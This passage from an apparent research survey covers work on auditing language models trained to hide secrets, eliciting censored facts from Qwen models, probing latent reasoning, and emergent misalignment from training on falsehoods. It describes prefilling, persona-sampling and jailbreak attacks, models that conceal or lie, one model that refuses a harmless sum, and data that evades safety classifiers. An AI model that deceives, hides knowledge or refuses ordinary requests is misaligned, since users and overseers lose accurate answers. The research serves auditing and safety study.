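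The white-box methods included the logit lens and a close relative, which compares an activation directly with the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. With sparse autoencoders, the researchers no longer chose features by strength alone, since many features are active on almost any text. They scored each feature $f$ by

$$\text{score}(f)=\Big(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}a_f(i)\Big)\cdot\log\frac{1}{d_f},$$

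where $a_f(i)$ is its strength at position $i$, $S$ is the set of positions examined, and $d_f$ is how often the feature is active in general. A feature for precious metals can then outrank a stronger but commonplace one. The auditor received either written descriptions of the top features or the tokens closest to them.

The researchers examined different positions depending on the secret. For the side constraint, they looked at the encoded instruction itself, and for gender, at the user's first-person pronouns, where they expected the model to represent who was speaking.

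The table gives the main results as percentages of correct guesses, except for the side constraint ("SSC"), where the figures are similarity scores out of 100. The auditor would guess gender correctly about 50% of the time by chance.

| Auditor receives | Taboo, standard | SSC, standard | Gender, standard | Taboo, direct | SSC, direct | Gender, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
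| + logit lens | 84.0 | 18.5 | 68.2 | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| + tokens closest to activations | 85.1 | 48.8 | 55.7 | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| + autoencoder descriptions | 62.4 | 19.9 | 85.4 | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| + autoencoder tokens | 84.7 | 35.0 | 57.6 | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| + prefilling | not tested | not tested | not tested | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| + user persona sampling | not tested | not tested | not tested | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

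On direct prompts, prefilling and user persona sampling nearly solved the side constraint and gender settings. The best white-box result in these tests was 87% for gender, using autoencoder descriptions. Adding noise to the model's activations or making its choice of words more random helped little. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant revealing secrets, also helped little. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that this may be because Gemma 2 9B can only take in about 8,000 tokens at once.

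White-box methods succeeded most clearly on Taboo with standard prompts, where three of them doubled the auditor's success rate. This shows that they can give the auditor information beyond what it gets from reading the hints. That information came specifically from the secret-keeping models. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the original Gemma instead, the results misled the auditor and its success rate fell to 19.4%.

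Almost nothing worked for Taboo on direct prompts. A model can refuse to name its word without representing the word internally at that moment, which leaves white-box methods with little to find. Training had also strongly suppressed the English word, which hindered prefilling. Prefilling worked noticeably better when the researchers combined it with a request for the word in another language.

Two versions of the paper's abstract differ on which approach worked best on Taboo. In one, white-box methods did best on Taboo and prefill-based attacks did best in the other two settings. In the version by Cywiński and colleagues on MATS's website, prefill-based attacks did best in all three. The direct-prompt results narrowly support the MATS version, but auditors succeeded only 7.2% of the time with prefill-based attacks and 4.1% with white-box methods, too rarely for either to be of much use.

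The high scores for prefilling also depended on the wording. In preliminary tests of ten openings on the gender models, success ranged from 44.6% to 88.0%, and the researchers used the best one in the main comparison. They could identify it because they already knew the secret, which a real auditor would not. The choice would hardly matter for the side constraint, where all ten openings scored at least 98%.

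Outside auditors usually have only black-box access to models before release, so it helps that black-box methods did so well. But user persona sampling requires making the model continue the user's message, which standard access does not usually allow.

### Reuse and the problem of artificial secrets

Cywiński and colleagues released their models and code, and others have since built on Taboo. *When activation oracles learn not to read* uses Taboo-trained models to test activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The paper partly separates cases where an oracle reads the secret from cases where it guesses. Besides asking for hints and demanding the word, it has the Taboo models write uninformative text, think about the word without revealing it, or answer an unrelated request. The reply to an unrelated request should contain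 no clues, so a correct answer from the oracle would suggest that training leaves a lasting trace of the word in the activations.

This kind of training had an unintended effect on a later Taboo model, which is based on Llama 3.3 70B and reuses Cywiński's refusal data. In an example on the model card hosted by FriendliAI, a user asks for the sum of two and two and wants only the number. The model, whose secret word is apparently "salt", refuses to reveal the sum and offers a hint about arithmetic. It answers normally when asked how many days are in a week. So it has learned, at least in part, to refuse requests that merely sound like demands for the secret.

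This is a small example of the main objection to the approach, that a model trained to keep a simple secret may not resemble one that hides something without being deliberately trained to. Casademunt and colleagues, including Cywiński, write that such artificial constructions "may not resemble naturally-occurring dishonesty". The objection matters most for the success of prefilling. A single round of fine-tuning taught these models both the secret and the refusal to reveal it. If the refusal mostly affects how the assistant begins its reply, prefilling works because it skips that beginning, and it might do much worse on a model that conceals things in some other way.

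Cywiński and colleagues concede much of this in the October paper. They note that secrets that arise more organically, over several stages of training, may be spread more widely across a model's activations and so be harder for their methods to find. They also accept that a person or a capable language model might uncover their test secrets just by asking several questions in a row. They defend the use of artificial secrets on the grounds that researchers know the right answer in advance, so they can tell whether a method has found it.

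That is a good reason to use such models to check whether a method can work at all. It gives much less reason to expect the same methods to perform best elsewhere, especially since the ranking already changes among these three families. For a more natural test, Cywiński and his co-authors later used Chinese models that censor politically sensitive topics.

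## Reasoning, censored models and supervision, late 2025 to November 2026

Before the work on censored models came out, Cywiński spent part of late 2025 studying reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. He and Bart Bussmann, a visiting researcher on the Meridian programme, were the main contributors to two short studies. Nanda, Conmy, Rajamanoharan and Joshua Engels advised on both.

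In one study they edited a model's chain of thought and checked whether the model noticed. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that the two models in that study rarely flagged the edits, but were more likely to notice ones that contradicted instructions or affected a decision. Napa and colleagues then tested four models more systematically. Even when warned that someone might have tampered with the text, the models did only modestly better than chance, and they were no better with their own reasoning than with another model's.

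### Sums in hidden vectors

The other study was about latent reasoning, which a model carries out in internal vectors instead of written text. Vectors can hold far more information than words, so developers may come to prefer latent reasoning, and then nobody could monitor a model by reading its chain of thought. Cywiński and Bussmann wanted to know whether existing interpretability methods could make up for the loss of this monitoring.

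They applied CODI, a method that compresses written reasoning into vectors, to Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model. CODI trains a single network on two tasks together. In the first, the network writes out the steps of a solution and then the answer. In the second, it produces six vectors in a row, taking each one as its next input, and then writes the answer. An extra term in the training objective pulls the network's internal state at the answer in the second task towards its state at the same point in the first.

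CODI's inventors had compared it with a separate model trained only to answer directly. Cywiński and Bussmann thought this unfair, because the separate model was not trained on worked solutions, and that training might improve accuracy even if the vectors do nothing. So they trained one model that could answer directly, reason in words or reason in vectors. The table gives its accuracy in per cent on three sets of arithmetic problems and one set of common-sense questions.

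| Mode | GSM8K (arithmetic) | MultiArith (arithmetic) | SVAMP (arithmetic) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 36.7 | 67.8 | 45.8 | 67.2 |
| Written reasoning | 42.1 | 80.4 | 48.5 | 64.8 |
| Latent reasoning | 41.6 | 83.3 | 48.5 | 66.9 |

On arithmetic, the vectors helped about as much as written reasoning did. On common-sense questions, neither kind of reasoning helped.

To see what the vectors contained, the researchers generated 1,000 three-step problems from 20 templates. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and then each member recruits 2 more. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens, which Cywiński had already used on the Taboo models, showed the 8 at the third vector and the 16 at the fifth. Across all the problems, the two intermediate results had high probabilities at those positions, even when the model answered wrongly. The final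 sum did not appear, but the solutions used in training had left out the last step.

A value can be readable without the model using it, so Cywiński and Bussmann tested for this with activation patching. They replaced one vector at a time with an average of the vectors from other problems. Accuracy did not change if those problems had the same intermediate value. If they had a different value, accuracy fell notably for the third and fifth vectors and did not change for the others.

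They also tried to change the answer in a predictable way. If the fifth vector in the example stood for 20 instead of 16, the answer should become 28. The model gave the predicted wrong answer much more often than with a random vector, but still not very often. The intervention is weak because the model can partly work out the answer from the original numbers, which are still in the prompt.

In the most convincing test, they blocked that route by averaging the model's activations on the prompt over 50 versions of each problem with different numbers. This kept the problem's structure but blurred the numbers, and the model then almost never answered correctly. Putting back the problem's own vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Vectors averaged from other problems with the same intermediate values worked just as well, while vectors with different values did not help.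 So on these problems, the two intermediate values account for nearly everything useful in the vectors.

The problems were very regular, though, and the model had learned to reason in words at the same time, which may have made its vectors more readable. Cywiński and Bussmann think that a model trained only by reinforcement learning, with no written solutions to imitate, might develop much stranger representations.

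In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) asked whether such models need their vectors at all. They tested CODI and another latent method, Coconut, on arithmetic and two sets of logic puzzles. On the puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers removed all the latent reasoning. Models that reasoned in words needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning to reach their final answer.

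They also used Cywiński's three-mode comparison, which changed the results substantially. The Llama version of CODI scored 56.0% on arithmetic, against 30.1% for a separate model that answers directly. But when one model learned all three modes, its direct answers were 2.4 percentage points more accurate than its latent reasoning. Across the four combinations of method and base model, the advantage of latent reasoning ranged from −2.4 to 5.9 points on arithmetic and never exceeded 0.3 points on the puzzles.

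That makes the 5-point gain on GSM8K in Cywiński and Bussmann's study look fragile, since the method and base model were the same and only the training differed. Their account of what the vectors contain holds up better. On arithmetic, where the models did need at least some of their vectors, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could recover a complete correct solution from the vectors for 65% to 93% of the problems the models answered correctly, and these did not come from fixed templates. They had less success when the model's answer was wrong.

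Cywiński and Bussmann had set a time limit on the project and did not take it further. In December 2025, Cywiński's mentor, Nanda, argued for "pragmatic" interpretability, a shift from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on concrete safety problems where researchers can measure progress. Cywiński's next paper fits this view well, but the view is Nanda's and should not be attributed to Cywiński.

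### Models that censor

Casademunt and colleagues studied the political censorship already present in Chinese models instead of artificial secrets. Helena Casademunt of Harvard University and Cywiński were equal first authors, and a coin flip decided their order. Two co-authors, Khoi Tran and Arya Jakkli, came up with the idea of trying interpretability techniques on these models.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models suit the purpose because they often answer questions about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs with falsehoods instead of simply refusing. They occasionally answer correctly, which is evidence that they have the knowledge and that their training suppresses it. The researchers used a 32-billion-parameter version and an 8-billion-parameter version that also handles images.

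They had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten to tune the methods and 90 to test them. They preferred questions that drew a mix of true and false answers over ones the model always refused, because they expected a known way of removing a model's tendency to refuse would easily beat the other methods on refused questions.

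To establish the truth, they collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model of roughly similar ability, and split them into single facts. They kept the facts that appeared at least three times and passed a check by another model, Gemini 3 Flash, which left more than 1,500. Gemini then scored each censored model's answers for honesty from 0 to 100 and recorded which facts each answer mentioned and which it contradicted. The standard of truth therefore depends on the output of two American models. That seems good enough for well-documented events, but a low score may also reflect a lack of knowledge, particularly in the smaller Qwen model.

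Three methods increased truthful answers most reliably:

- **Next-token completion** drops the formatting that marks a conversation between a user and an assistant. The model instead continues a document in which a "censored Chinese AI" dodges the question, a commentator remarks on this, and an "Unbiased AI" is about to reply.
- **Few-shot prompting** puts 16 earlier questions and truthful answers, on unrelated subjects, in front of the sensitive question.
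- **Honesty fine-tuning** trains the model on general examples of honesty, such as admitting to a deception in its previous reply.

Over ten answers to each question, the smaller model revealed 26% of the facts without intervention and 73% after honesty fine-tuning. None of the fine-tuning data concerned the censored topics, so the model must have learned these facts before then.

It is less clear that the methods work by making a model more honest. Few-shot prompting helped even when the examples were ordinary chat unrelated to truthfulness, and so did fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and replies. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of their best methods mainly impair the model's ability to hide information. An auditor who wants the facts can use these methods either way, but they may not work on a model trained more robustly to conceal information.

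The methods also ranked differently than they had on artificial secrets. User persona sampling, the best method in several of those tests, lowered the honesty score. The smaller model tended to stop after a few words, while the larger one finished the user's message and then wrote another censored reply. Sparse autoencoders did not do much better. A few features seemed to add information, but most only reflected words already in the text, and the researchers left the method out of the main comparison.

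Cywiński then tried next-token completion and few-shot prompting on three much larger models: DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. All three started with honesty scores below 30. Both methods raised the scores considerably and made falsehoods and refusals less common. DeepSeek-R1 often wrote in its reasoning that the user had been asking a wide range of factual questions, and then answered the sensitive one. With next-token completion, the models often went on to invent more questions that a Chinese AI would censor. Casademunt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have learned which topics are off limits. No method eliminated false answers on any model.

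Detecting falsehoods was easier than preventing them. The researchers showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. The censored models judged accuracy nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini. Asking for a confession instead worked fairly well on the larger Qwen model, though it produced more false alarms. The smaller Qwen model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

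Cywiński also trained linear probes on 306 pairs of examples built from unrelated statements. Both examples in a pair contained the same statement, but the user had asked for accurate information in one and false information in the other. The probes nearly matched the self-check on the smaller model and did worse on the larger one. They take much less compute to run, because they need only the model's activations and no extra text.

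Casademunt and Cywiński's summary of this part of the work, "lie detection is easy", may be too strong. They left out answers for which their measures of honesty disagreed, which are presumably the hardest to classify, though they report that other ways of separating honest from dishonest answers gave similar results. A model that lies strategically might also lie when asked to check its own answer, whereas these models seem to censor a topic but not judgements about it.

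ICML's 2026 listings include the paper by Casademunt and colleagues. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a paper from the conference's Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop.

### Training a model against its beliefs

*Knowingly Wrong* came out of Cywiński's first documented role as a supervisor. In summer 2026 he supervised a team at London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs, a 13-week programme in which teams of three or four write a paper with an experienced researcher. LASR Labs advertised the round as running from 20 July to 16 October. Ariana Villegas-Suarez, Guido Freire and Sohan Venkatesh were the paper's equal first authors, and Cywiński was its last author.

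The November 2026 paper is about emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after developers fine-tune a model on narrow data. Jan Betley and others described it in 2025. Most demonstrations use plainly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, which few developers would train on deliberately. The LASR team instead used harmless falsehoods, and hypothesised that a model becomes more misaligned the more strongly it disbelieves what it learns to say.

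They took questions on mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, and had a model answer them wrongly. The model then rewrote each answer three times, each time making it more wrong. GPT-4.1-mini rated all the answers for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the team sorted them into five levels. In one example, the answer at the mildest level puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, the one at the middle level puts it in London, and the one at the highest level has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The scale is evidently rough, since London is arguably a smaller error than Madrid, but on a sample of mathematics answers the ratings agreed well with those of a larger model.

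The team fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately, then asked it unrelated, open-ended questions. After training on mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the highest, with little loss of general ability. In all four subjects, misalignment correlated strongly with the original model's disbelief in the answers, at above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another.

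The fine-tuned models gave wrong answers when they wrote freely, but when given a choice between a true answer and a false one, they still assigned the true one a higher probability. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this internal inconsistency and suggest that it causes the misalignment. This experiment can't establish whether it does, because the answers a model rates least likely to be true are also the most absurd, and training on absurd answers might cause misalignment for some other reason.

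Their second experiment addresses part of this problem. It is also closer to practice, since developers update models with facts that contradict what the models learned earlier. Such updates are a form of continual learning, the topic Cywiński started with. The team chose 12 facts from Wikipedia's current events pages that the model was highly confident in, and reversed each one. They generated the training answers in two ways. In the "instructed" version, they told the model to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. In the "immersive" version, they gave it a description of a world where the false fact was true, along with the consequences. They removed the instructions and descriptions before training, so the model learned only from the questions and answers.

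To measure how much belief in the truth survived, they applied a linear probe that scores statements for truthfulness:

$$m=\frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}}-\bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{true}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{false}}$ are the average scores for statements of the true fact and the implanted false one, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated text. A large $m$ means the model still represents the truth, and a negative $m$ means the false fact has replaced it.

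All the models trained on the instructed version asserted the false fact, but their misalignment increased with $m$. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on the other. With so few facts, the true value of the second correlation could be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. A fact about Pluto caused more misalignment than its $m$ would predict.

The immersive version caused less misalignment than the instructed one for 11 of the 12 facts, and it usually pushed $m$ below zero. This is better evidence for the proposed cause than the correlations, because the false fact is the same in both versions. But the team changed the framing, which could also affect misalignment in ways that don't involve belief. Even at the same $m$, misalignment rose more slowly with the immersive version, so surviving belief cannot be the whole explanation. A simple word-counting classifier could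 also tell the two versions apart by their wording. Perhaps answers written under orders to conceal the truth reflect that attitude, and the model learns it along with the fact. A more direct test would change the model's belief while keeping the training answers identical.

Whatever the cause of the misalignment, the data behind it was hard to detect before training. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o, used as a judge of harm, flagged at most 1.2%. For comparison, both flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. The team also tried persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. These responded to the false facts, but about equally for both versions, so they did not show that one would do more harm. Ordinary tests after training would still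 detect the misalignment, since it shows up on general questions.

The team tested only Qwen and Gemma models and only one fine-tuning method, which adjusts a small set of added weights. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues propose studying censorship in further work, because learning to withhold a fact may have different effects from learning to contradict it. The paper lists Cywiński's affiliation as the Warsaw University of Technology, where he was in the third year of his doctorate, according to the dates on his CV.
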